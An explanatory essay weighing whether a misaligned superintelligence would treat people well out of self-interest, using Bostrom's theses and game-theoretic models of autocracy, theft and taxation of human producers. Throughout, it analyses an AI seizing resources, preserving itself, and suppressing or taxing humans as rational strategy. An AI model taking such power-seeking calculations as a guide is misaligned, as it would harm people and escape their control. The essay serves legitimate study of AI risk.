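# Would a superintelligence treat people well out of self-interest?

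## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task that matters for achieving its goals. Some writers argue that such a system, if it looked far enough ahead, would avoid making people miserable even if it cared nothing for them. They reason that miserable people work badly and rebel or leave when they can, while contented people produce more and cause less trouble. On this view, the system would treat people decently as a form of maintenance, because it could foresee the effects of neglect.

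The economist Henry Thompson models the idea formally in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Thompson imagines a system that wants to make as many paperclips as it can and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which people own, and Thompson asks when it would do better by buying the zinc, or taking only part of it, than by seizing everything. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, makes the argument informally, with bees in place of people. Humans could wipe out bees, but now that they understand pollination, they have a selfish reason to protect them. The comparison fits the claim well because humans are far more powerful than bees and became more protective as they learned more. But humans have this reason only while bees remain the cheapest source of pollination.

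A superintelligence could treat people well out of self-interest without considering moral arguments binding. For example, it could keep people comfortable to protect its zinc supply. This claim is easy to confuse with the idea that intelligence brings moral insight, so that a mind that understood enough would see that cruelty is wrong and give it up.

The argument from self-interest is for the case where developers have failed to train a superintelligence to care about people and it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what the people it affects want. The hope that such training will succeed is a separate view. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), for example, recommends treating the most advanced AI systems somewhat as good parents treat children, supporting their autonomy so that they come to hold values as their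 own. If that worked, people would be safe because the system wanted them to be.

The argument assumes that the system will foresee how people react to what it does. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They say most AI research develops agents that treat the world as a fixed, external source of feedback, but deploying an agent changes how everyone around it behaves. They expect a very capable problem-solver developed this way to cooperate poorly. Such a system might underestimate how much people's misery would harm its own interests. A superintelligence would presumably have every reason to correct this error, but people might be harmed before it did.

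### What the system wants, and what it wants as a means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use drivers as an example in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Drivers have all sorts of destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel at some point. Reaching the destination is the final goal, and getting fuel is an instrumental one. The claim is that treating people well would be an instrumental goal for a superintelligence.

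Most of the debate takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can be used for calculating the digits of pi as well as for curing disease. He allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a very complex goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

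Bostrom also responds here to the hope that a superintelligence would behave well because it understood moral truths. One possible response is David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on it. Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, he argues, a system might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

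The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible and leaves open what developers will build. Bostrom says that someone might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, though he suspects that one that values only digits of pi would be technically easier. The thesis therefore removes a reason to assume that a superintelligence would care about people, but it does not prove that a superintelligence would be indifferent to them.

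Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is survival, because an agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Another is acquiring resources, which can be useful even when the goal is limited. A system that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering material after making them, in order to check the count again and again, as long as the checking didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about. People are relevant to such agents as possible threats and as users of land, energy and matter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger comes from indifference and doesn't require malice.

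Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes the step from useful means to danger. He points out that it depends on what it takes for an action to "promote" a goal, and argues that neither of two accounts from the philosophical literature, one in terms of probability and one in terms of fit, supports the alarming conclusion. If he is right, the claim that almost any far-sighted system has reason to keep people content is also in doubt, because it too is about means that serve almost any goal.

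Sharadin also notes that philosophers used this form of argument to support hopeful conclusions long before Bostrom used it to support a gloomy one. On a common reading, Kant held that people have reason to want a world in which people help one another, because they will sometimes need help whatever their aims. The claim about superintelligence descends from that argument. But Kant's version assumes agents with limited bodies and minds, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about how far a superintelligence would share those limits.

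"Self-interest", for such a system, means whatever best serves its own final goal. It need not involve selfish feelings or any attachment to itself. A paperclip-maker that shut itself down because a better machine would make more paperclips in its place would be acting in its self-interest. Bostrom observes that software can copy itself and move between bodies, so it may care more about the survival of its goal than of any particular machine. He adds that an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it might rewrite itself to make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify the change. This favours the optimists, because the agent would then have a reason to keep its promises even when doing so didn't serve its other goals. But it would have a self-interested reason to make the change only if other agents' trust was useful to it.

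Bostrom grants that someone might set up a situation in which treating people well was the best way to achieve an alien goal, but he worries about what happens when the situation changes.

### Survival, freedom from misery, flourishing

"Treating people well" can mean ensuring their survival, their freedom from misery, or their flourishing. Freedom from misery means living without severe or lasting suffering. Flourishing also requires health, liberty, and room for people to pursue lives that they themselves think worth living. An argument for expecting one of these outcomes may not support expecting the next.

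Suppose a system keeps ten thousand people as insurance, in case its machines ever develop a fault that only people can repair. It feeds them, treats any illness that would kill them, and confines them in a guarded compound where they are cold, frightened and often in pain. This policy secures their survival and nothing else. If the system found that frightened people are clumsy at repairs, it might heat the compound and supply painkillers. That would make the people less miserable, but the system would still have no reason to let them leave.

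Thompson attaches such a condition to his own conclusion. A patient system would have reason to refrain from torture insofar as torture reduces what people produce. Under this argument, the system has no reason to avoid suffering that doesn't set back its goals. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) that outcomes with severe suffering on a vast scale deserve about as much attention as extinction. If they are right, a guarantee of survival alone could be worth very little, and in the worst cases survival could be worse than extinction.

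### When good conduct pays

Discussions of why an agent that cares only about its own ends would ever forgo an advantage usually start with the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) introduces it with two bank robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

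The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives a numerical example of the same structure. Two construction firms bid for city contracts. If both bid high, each earns 3 (the cooperation payoff). If only one undercuts, it earns 5 (the temptation) and the other earns 0. If both undercut, each earns 1 (the punishment). With a single contract, each firm earns more by undercutting, whatever the other does.

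Repetition can change this, because players can respond in later rounds to bad conduct in earlier ones. But if both sides know which round is the last, they will defect in it, since nothing follows. Cooperating in the round before is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation among strictly rational players therefore needs an open-ended series. Game theorists describe such a series with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one round later is worth now. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 today. The factor can also represent the chance that there will be another round, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that this is why people tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

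Now suppose that if either firm undercuts once, the other undercuts in every later round. Let δ be the discount factor. A firm that always cooperates earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A firm that undercuts earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

| Discount factor | Cooperate for ever | Undercut now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
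| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The two columns meet at 0.5. In general, cooperation holds up under permanent retaliation when

**δ ≥ (temptation − cooperation) / (temptation − punishment)**

which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The top line is what a firm gains at once by cheating. The bottom line is how far its income falls, from the one good round to all the bad ones after it. Raise the temptation from 5 to 9 and the required discount factor goes up to 0.75, so a richer prize takes more patience to resist. The required patience also rises as the punishment gets milder, which is what happens when one side is too weak to hurt the other much.

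Patience makes cooperation possible but not certain. Mutual undercutting remains a stable outcome however patient the firms are, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Among patient players, the chapter's "folk theorem" also allows any division of the gains that leaves both sides better off than mutual undercutting, including very lopsided ones. A superintelligence could therefore have a stable, cooperative arrangement with people that gave them scarcely more than open conflict would.

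How far ahead an agent looks, its time horizon, in effect depends on its discount factor. At 0.5, a payoff ten rounds away keeps about a thousandth of its value, and at 0.99 it keeps about nine tenths. AI research also uses "time horizon" for an unrelated measure of ability, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's web page of later measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how much it would give up today for a benefit next year. A system could score very high on METR's measure while pursuing an objective that counted only the next five minutes.

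### Where the positions part

Those who think self-interest would protect people and those who do not can agree on all of this arithmetic but disagree about which numbers to use.

- **Punishment.** Could anyone make bad treatment costly to a superintelligence, whether people themselves, their governments or other AI systems? If nobody could, retaliation drops out of the calculation, and any cost has to come from the damage that the system does to its own supplies.
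- **Usefulness.** Would people go on producing something that the system could not get more cheaply by removing them and putting their land, energy and matter to another purpose?
- **Time horizon.** Would the system give enough weight to the distant future for later losses to outweigh a gain now, and would that future still include a need for people?
- **Objective.** What is the system's final goal? It determines what counts as a payoff in the first place, and so whether human misery is a cost to the system, a matter of no consequence, or conceivably something it wants.

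## The argument that misery breeds instability

Miserable people are a danger to whoever controls them. A danger that looks negligible in any one year may be almost certain to cause harm at some point over ten thousand years, and a superintelligence with a distant goal would have to plan for all of those years.

1. The system's final goal extends far into the future, so losses centuries from now count for nearly as much as losses today.
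2. Miserable people resist, sabotage their work and conceal what they know.
3. Suppressing them costs resources, and it can fail.
4. Over the whole period, decent conditions cost less than suppression plus the damage done when suppression fails.
5. A system that is good at pursuing its goal will therefore provide decent conditions.

Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, gives a reason to expect an AI to be as far-sighted as the first premise assumes. He argues that people plan over short periods partly because they die and partly because their ancestors, who died even younger, passed on instincts that undervalue the future. An AI has no fixed lifespan and may have to live with the results of its conduct indefinitely, and Hall writes that "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". An AI that expects to last can't hope, as a human tyrant can, to die before the consequences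 arrive.

The second premise covers withheld help as well as open revolt. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, restates his 2008 argument that any intelligence with adequate foresight will realise that disregard for others works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". His post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* also counts merely withholding help as a punishment. Suppose a technician who hates the system notices a crack in a cooling pipe and keeps quiet. The system loses the cooling plant and may never learn that anyone could have warned it. The Effective Altruism Forum post that compares people with bees adds that small groups have sometimes done great harm to far stronger opponents, because people with nothing to lose can be extraordinarily tenacious and inventive.

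Suppressing such people takes effort. Self-Aware Systems (2009), the website of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, describes a contest in which each party makes itself so complicated that its competitors must waste resources on sensing and modelling it. Weaker parties have an advantage here, because setting a hard problem seems to be much easier than solving one. This rests on the unproven conjecture that P is not equal to NP, which most computer scientists accept. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product may take longer than anyone could wait. People under surveillance might likewise talk in code, keep irregular habits and hide what they were building. Omohundro concludes that some range of weaker parties could coexist with stronger ones, and that the waste on all sides gives everyone a reason to look for a peaceful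 arrangement.

According to the forum post, greater capability makes the alternatives to conflict easier, as well as conflict itself, so even if a superintelligence could suppress people with little effort, suppression might not be its easiest option. If people acquired a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish, the same technology would probably let a diver deal with the one jellyfish in her way, and hardly anyone would then bother with extermination. A system that wanted more electricity might similarly invent a better way to collect energy, or keep sharing the existing supply to avoid a war of attrition over it.

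Hall also cites a 2006 World Bank survey to show what a breakdown of order would put at stake. It estimated total wealth per person in high-income countries at $439,063. About 80% of this was intangible, split roughly equally between people's education and skills and the value of their institutions. Natural resources made up only 2%, against 26% in low-income countries. He takes this as evidence that lying, cheating and stealing bring gains only in the very short term, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to understand this.

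### A small risk over a long period

Suppose that keeping people miserable carries a 0.1% chance each year of a serious disruption, such as the loss of factories that the system cannot quickly rebuild. If the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of avoiding a serious disruption for 10,000 years is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 99.995%.

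| Period | At 0.1% a year | At 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 years | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 years | 99.995% | 63.2% |

The right-hand column shows the effect of better conditions that cut the yearly risk to a tenth. The system would still be more likely than not to suffer a disruption within 10,000 years, but the average number of disruptions would fall from ten to one.

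How much output the system would give up to reduce the risk depends on how bad a disruption is. If each one does damage equal to 50 years' output, cutting the yearly risk by 0.09 percentage points saves an average of 4.5% of a year's output every year. The system should accept any improvement in how it treats people that uses less output than this.

The price it would pay rises steeply if a single disruption could end its project for good. Suppose the system produces the same amount every year until that happens. Let h be the yearly risk and δ the discount factor from one year to the next. The expected value of all its output is then

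**one year's output / (1 − δ(1 − h))**

A system that doesn't discount the future (δ = 1) can expect 1,000 years of output when h is 0.1% and 10,000 years when h is 0.01%. It would break even if it gave up nine tenths of its output every year to get the lower risk. With a discount factor of 0.999 it would give up as much as 45%, with 0.99 about 8%, and with 0.9 less than 1%. So a patient system has reason to give up some output every year for calm, and a large share if the danger is permanent, while an impatient system facing the same danger would give up hardly any.

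Writers who defend versions of this argument have different dangers in mind, and how well the system would have to treat people depends on the danger.

### Fear of revolt

Waser's villagers are the plainest version of this argument. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers several ways greater intelligence might improve an AI's conduct, including by giving it direct instrumental motives, and judges them all insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon replied in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) to a talk in which Joshua Fox made the same case. Fox argued that benevolence based on self-interest depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward, which humans may lack when they deal with a superintelligence. He used the human treatment of horses to illustrate its limits.

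Cannon thought the example too narrow, given the growing influence of the animal rights movement. His more interesting objection was that pursuing some goals can destroy what those goals depend on. A system that wants to make money needs an economy, and one that wants to win at chess or war needs opponents. Cannon doubted that a system that wiped these out would deserve to be called a superintelligence. He also doubted that a system could last long if it was too rigid to respond to the evolutionary pressures that, in his view, have made people more benevolent. But he was only doubting that such systems would last, and he agreed with Fox that nobody should rely on benevolence to emerge by itself and that developers should take great care to build it in.

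The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* extends the fear of revolt to a fear of general breakdown. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into and return to after a disturbance, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. The essay's claim is that cooperation is an attractor in complex adaptive systems, and that defection is the exception. It takes its main comparison from the biologist Michael Levin, who describes cancer as what happens when a cell loses touch with the larger body and reverts to pursuing its own growth. A cancer can flourish for a while, but it depends on the body it is destroying. In the same way, a superintelligence that turned on people could set off a cascade of failures in the infrastructure and sources of information that sustained it. On this view defection appeals only to agents that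 cannot foresee all of its consequences, so it should appeal less as intelligence grows. (The essay also expects systems trained on human writing to absorb human values, but that is a separate argument.)

Waser uses the same idea of an attractor in a post on moral principles, and adds that submitting to slavery is not an attractor when people have a choice. If so, a social order that depends on people putting up with misery would always be liable to collapse.

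If this version is sound, it secures people's survival and spares them much misery, because the system would have to relieve any suffering that might drive them to strike back. The protection would extend to some who could do no harm themselves, such as small children, because their parents could sabotage a power station. It would not extend to people whose suffering left them too weak or too isolated to act, unless others knew of it and cared. The argument secures flourishing only in part. People have fought for liberty as well as for food, so the system might have to grant some liberty to keep the peace, but it would have no reason to grant more than people were prepared to fight for.

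### Keeping options open

A system that did not fear people might still hesitate to do something it couldn't undo. The forum post on bees makes this argument with an example from nature. Zoologists have observed gelada monkeys, relatives of the baboon, letting Ethiopian wolves roam close to their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, an easier meal. A wolf that ate a young monkey would risk the arrangement for one meal.

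In the parable of the bees, set in 10,000 BC, a "Bee Intelligentsia" writes papers warning that humans are about to become unimaginably powerful and may destroy the hive. The danger is real, but the bees overrate it because they don't realize that pollination will make them valuable to humans. The post suggests that people may also be unable to see what a superintelligence would want from them. It might, for instance, use them to search for rare orchids or to teach it what food, art or moral feeling is like. A superintelligence might not know what it will want from people either, and the possibility that they would turn out to be useful later could be enough to make it leave them alone, or even look after them.

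Suppose the system sees a 1% chance that people will one day provide something worth 1,000 units of whatever it values. If it doesn't discount the future, keeping that chance is worth 10 units today, and it should preserve humanity if doing so would take fewer than 10 units in total. Waiting also lets it learn more and decide later, which extinction would make impossible.

*Attractor Basins* makes a related argument from rarity. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and people have found no sign of intelligent life beyond Earth. Drawing on work by the astronomer David Kipping, the essay infers that such life may be extraordinarily rare and compares destroying it to burning the only library. The argument appeals to the permanent loss of information, not to morality. A self-interested system would care about that loss to the extent that the information might someday serve its goal.

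This version most clearly secures survival, and for humanity as a whole more than for each person alive, since a system can keep an option open with a modest population. It would also have some reason to avoid misery, if it thought misery made people less likely to have anything to offer, and some reason to preserve a variety of skills and cultures, because it couldn't tell in advance which would matter. The forum post accepts that such an arrangement might amount to domestication. It notes that Bengal cats no longer have to spend their energy looking for food, and suggests that some forms of human domestication could allow more flourishing than people have achieved by themselves. But keeping the option open doesn't by itself require that much flourishing.

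### Diversity as insurance

A system might also value people because they differ from it, and so might survive a catastrophe that destroyed it. *Make Superintelligence Loving*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, makes this part of an evolutionary argument. In its account, the superintelligences that remain after long enough periods will be those with the traits that best help them last. Their hardware, software and tasks will have changed, and only the striving to survive will have stayed constant. A system that lasted for aeons might therefore come to identify with that striving and recognise it in every living thing.

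A superintelligence that identified with life in general would benefit from a world full of different kinds of life. When an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs, small mammals and fish survived and repopulated the Earth. If some future disaster destroyed all digital minds, such a system would want other creatures to carry on. The proposal allows that ruthless systems might win over a decade or so, and suggests only that inclusive ones could do better over centuries or millennia. It therefore recommends getting early systems to think about the very long term before they become too powerful to influence. *Message to Any Future AI* takes a similar approach by addressing arguments to the AI itself, and estimates the resulting gain in humanity's chance of survival at about 1%. It lists benevolence as a possible instrumental goal for most types of advanced AI.

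Waser bases his version of the diversity argument on performance. He cites Scott Page's work on diverse groups to argue that many diverse entities do better than a single immense one. He concludes that sociability will always become the stronger drive eventually, whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. But he concedes that a less developed system could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, and he wants developers to give AI systems moral emotions that the systems cannot remove.

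A superintelligence that wanted insurance against catastrophe would have a reason to preserve life, but it would have a reason to preserve people only if they added something that other species don't. It would also have little reason to protect them from misery, since a wretched population can still carry on the species. Waser's form of the argument would do the most for people of all the versions. If the system benefits from minds that approach problems in their own way, it has a reason to leave people healthy, educated and free enough to do so, which comes close to flourishing. But this holds only if people can contribute something that a superintelligence couldn't get by building varied minds of its own.

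The weakest premise of the stability argument is that suppressing people takes substantial resources and can fail. A system far more capable than its subjects might keep them helpless with very few resources.

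## The argument from a ruler's stake in its subjects

A population that could overthrow its ruler may never try. Each person who resists takes the whole risk and gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so most people wait for others to act. The economist Mancur Olson uses this logic in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) to explain how ruthless autocrats from the first pharaohs to Saddam Hussein stayed in power while their subjects suffered terribly. If he is right, a superintelligence may have less to fear from miserable people than the argument from stability assumes. But Olson also describes a motive for restraint that doesn't depend on fear, which is that a ruler who lives off what people produce gets less when they produce less.

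Olson got the idea while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson explains why people might prefer a warlord who stays and keeps taking to bandits who soon leave. People who expect roving bandits, he argues, have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A "stationary bandit" keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share, so his subjects keep the rest and have a reason to work and invest. He collects more than he could by plunder. He also gains by forbidding murder and maiming, since every subject pays him tax, and by paying for public goods that make his subjects more productive. Olson calls this stake in total output an encompassing interest.

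Suppose people would produce 100 units a year if nobody taxed them, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax.

| Tax rate | Total output | Ruler's take | Left to the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ruler who wants as much revenue as possible sets the tax rate at 50%. Self-interest keeps him from raising it to 80%, but also from lowering it to 20%, which would leave people far better off.

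He is similarly selective about public goods. In Olson's example, a ruler who takes a third of all income keeps spending on them until the last unit spent raises total income by three units. He would turn down a clinic that cost 1 unit and raised output by 2, because his share of the gain would be only two thirds of a unit. If a clinic made people happier but no more productive, he would have no reason to build it.

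A ruler who also earns income in the same economy has a larger stake in it. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a democratic majority with market earnings takes less for itself than an autocrat would. Suppose the last dollar of tax shrinks the national income by three dollars, and the tax rate is one third. The autocrat gains a dollar and loses a dollar of other tax revenue, so he breaks even. A majority that earns a third of the national income also loses a dollar of earnings, so it would do better with a lower rate. A superintelligence might be in the majority's position if it made most of its income by selling things to people, but it would be in the autocrat's if it lived only by taking from them.

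### How far a ruler's interest goes

Olson objects to calling autocracies "predatory", because a stationary bandit is more like a rancher who waters and protects his cattle than a wolf hunting elk. The rancher is better for the herd, but he looks after the animals for what they yield. An autocrat also keeps demanding more after he is comfortable. Olson thinks autocrats harm society mostly through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible would similarly have unlimited use for whatever it could take.

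Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, uses a simple model to show that people might even do worse under a settled ruler than under bandits. Each producer divides a unit of time between making things and guarding them. Under anarchy, a producer who spends a share x of the time on guarding makes 1 − x and keeps a share x of that. The best choice is to split the time evenly, which leaves the producer with 1/4. A ruler who hires guards can get rid of the bandits and raise total output by 60%, but he takes the whole increase, and producers still end up with 1/4.

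That result assumes that producers can hide as much from the ruler as from bandits. If the ruler is better at finding what they hide, so that they keep only x² of what they make, they do best by spending two thirds of their time on guarding. This leaves them with 4/27, or about 0.15, which is less than they get under anarchy. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding hidden goods. Olson's ruler avoids wasting producers' time on guarding by setting a tax rate that they believe he will stick to, but Skaperdas doubts that they would believe a promised rate much below what the ruler could take by force.

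The ruler also has to expect to stay in power. Olson points out that an autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. An autocrat with no reason to care about the future at all becomes a roving bandit again. Subjects therefore have reason to mean it when they say "long live the king", and they may benefit from a hereditary monarchy even if the heir has no talent for the job.

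But many long-lived dictators have ruled over poor economies. Debs (2010), in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, argues that Olson's theory fails to explain this because it assumes a ruler's policies don't affect how long he lasts. A dictator has to delegate, and an official who runs a province well may become a rival. So the dictator may move officials around too quickly for them to achieve anything, as Mobutu did in Zaire, or waste resources so that nobody can tell which officials are competent. In Debs's models, very weak and very strong dictators have good incentives to promote growth, but those in between don't. A superintelligence that nobody could replace might therefore behave as Olson predicts, while a less secure one might see prosperous, well-organised people as a threat and keep them poor.

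*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises a more basic objection. It questions whether stationary bandits are much better than roving ones, since Olson treats them much like profit-maximising firms and Stalin and Mao did not behave like that. This objection may be weaker for a superintelligence, which many writers expect to pursue its goal more consistently than any human ruler. But that goal might be making paperclips or anything else, and the superintelligence would care about output only as far as it served that goal.

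### A system that people can still punish

Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligence in four games, most of which put people in a weaker position than the one before. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) presented the paper that November and complained that people who expect AI to bring disaster had produced few serious models of their own. At least one economist had already tried to model a paperclip-maker's restraint. In a 2018 paper that Thompson cites, Joshua Gans argued that such a system might not try to seize everything because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs that it couldn't control. Thompson considers the harder case, in which the system can control them.

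In the opening game, people are still strong enough to punish the system. It can buy their zinc or steal it. Buying gives people their best outcome, but stealing is more profitable for the system if people do nothing in response. If it steals, people can either accept the loss or take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine, a cap on the system's electricity or the loss of its internet access. The penalty leaves the system worse off than if it had paid, but imposing it also harms people.

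Thompson works backwards from the last move. Suppose people would lose 10 units from the theft and 4 from punishing it. They would punish it, so the system, foreseeing this, buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, they would do better to let it go, so the system steals. A harsher penalty makes no difference then, because people still wouldn't impose it. A sanction has to be credible, meaning that people can carry it out and would find it worth doing.

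By the same arithmetic, people would not punish a theft that took 3 from them if punishing it would lose them 4. Thompson accepts this and compares it to the crime that societies tolerate because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. But a system could take a great deal through many small thefts if people had no way to punish them together without losing more than the thefts took.

### Flight to a rival

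In the next game, equally strong systems control neighboring areas, and no government is strong enough to punish them. Each system can take anything from the people in its own area but nothing from its rivals. People can respond to a theft by moving part of their zinc production to a rival's area.

The game repeats indefinitely, and the system can now "skim", which means taking less than everything so that people prefer to stay. If it ever steals everything, they flee and never come back, and it can then take only from the production that stayed behind. A patient system skims, because a moderate take every year is worth more to it than one large take followed by small ones. It never buys zinc, because skimming always yields more. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which powerful systems compete for people by taking less from them.

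People can gain by fleeing only if the rival takes less than the system they are leaving, so if every system took everything, they would have nowhere better to go. Thompson assumes the rival would take less, and suggests that it might need less zinc or be more benevolent. He also has to assume that a system strong enough to defy every government can't close its borders.

Competition between rulers can also be wasteful. In Skaperdas's model, rulers who compete to control producers use up all the benefits of protection in their struggle, so the producers gain nothing from being protected. Rivals could also make a superintelligence less patient. Olson notes that when war makes borders uncertain, an autocrat cares less about the long-term future of any particular territory, even if he expects to go on ruling somewhere. A system that expected a rival to capture its mines next year would have good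 reason to extract as much as it could from them now.

### A ruler with no rivals

People may be unable to escape because the systems collude, or because one is far stronger than the rest. Thompson relies most directly on Olson in this case. The system can trade, steal everything, or tax people, leaving them enough zinc to give them a reason to keep making it. People have no moves in this game. Their only protection is that they would produce less if the system stole everything, because they would have lost the incentive or because the theft would have destroyed their means of production.

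Let S be what the system gets from stealing everything in the first year, s what it can take in each later year, and T what it gets each year if it taxes people instead. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T, and T larger than s. With a discount factor of δ, taxing people for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) today. Stealing everything is worth S at once plus δs/(1 − δ) for all the later years. The system therefore taxes if

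T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), which can be rearranged as

**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T**

The right-hand side is what the system gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing. The left-hand side is how much its takings would drop from the year of a theft to the years after it, discounted by one year. Thompson uses the same condition for skimming in the flight game. The condition for the two construction firms also has this form, but here nobody has to retaliate, because the system is punished by the fall in its own income.

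With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, a system that taxes gives up 4 now in return for an extra 4 in every later year. The condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the system taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both plans are worth 12. At 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and stealing is worth 28. With some other values of S, T and s, the discount factor would have to be higher than 0.5 for the system to tax.

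| First theft (S) | Yearly tax (T) | Yearly take after a theft (s) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 100 | 6 | 2 | 0.96 |

In the second row, people keep producing a good deal after the system has taken everything, perhaps because it can force them to. If it could force them to yield 6 a year, as much as the tax would bring in, no amount of patience would make it choose the tax. Thompson's result therefore depends on his assumption that forced labour is less productive. That was often true under human overseers, but it might not be under a superintelligence that could watch every worker at once.

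The last row describes people whose accumulated wealth is large compared with what they yield each year. A system that could seize all their buildings, machines and refined metal would need a discount factor of about 0.96 to leave them alone. Even a system that cared equally about every future year would fall below that threshold if it had more than about a 4% chance each year of permanently losing control of people, because it would have to discount later income by that risk.

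Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because a digital mind can keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan, which is much the same reason Hall gives. Such a system could be around to collect the later income, but its final goal might not give that income much weight, and people might no longer be the ones producing it.

Thompson also warns that one proposed safety measure could backfire. Some researchers have suggested training AI systems to care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. In his model, a powerful system with short-term interests is the one that steals everything. But this warning applies to a short-sighted system that is already powerful, whereas the researchers hope that a short-sighted system would be less likely to seek such power.

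A patient ruler might go further and limit its own power to take. Thompson suggests that it could commit to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share, or due process before it took anything. If people trusted these limits, they would invest more, and the system might gain more zinc than it gave up. Olson, however, argues that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because no court or other power in the country can overrule him. Bostrom suggests that an AI might rewrite itself to value keeping its promises and let others verify the change. This would be one way around the problem, but people would have to be able to check the code of a mind far more capable than their own.

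### Payment in advance

In the last game, the system has one chance to take from people and no stake in what they do afterwards. This could happen if many systems each had only a weak hold on people's zinc. Thompson points out that the system can't steal zinc that nobody has made yet, so stealing everything may not be its best choice. He adapts the game from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

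People move first, choosing whether to produce a large surplus of zinc or only as much as they need. If they produce a surplus, the system steals it. If they don't, there is so little to take that the system would do better to use its energy and attention elsewhere. It can then ignore people, or pay them in advance to make zinc for it.

The system pays in advance if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere. Suppose the zinc is worth 6 to the system on arrival, and ignoring people is worth 3 today. The system then pays if its discount factor over the wait is at least 3/6, or 0.5. If ignoring people were worth 5.7, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.95. So even this system, which has no stake in the longer future, has to be patient enough to wait for delivery.

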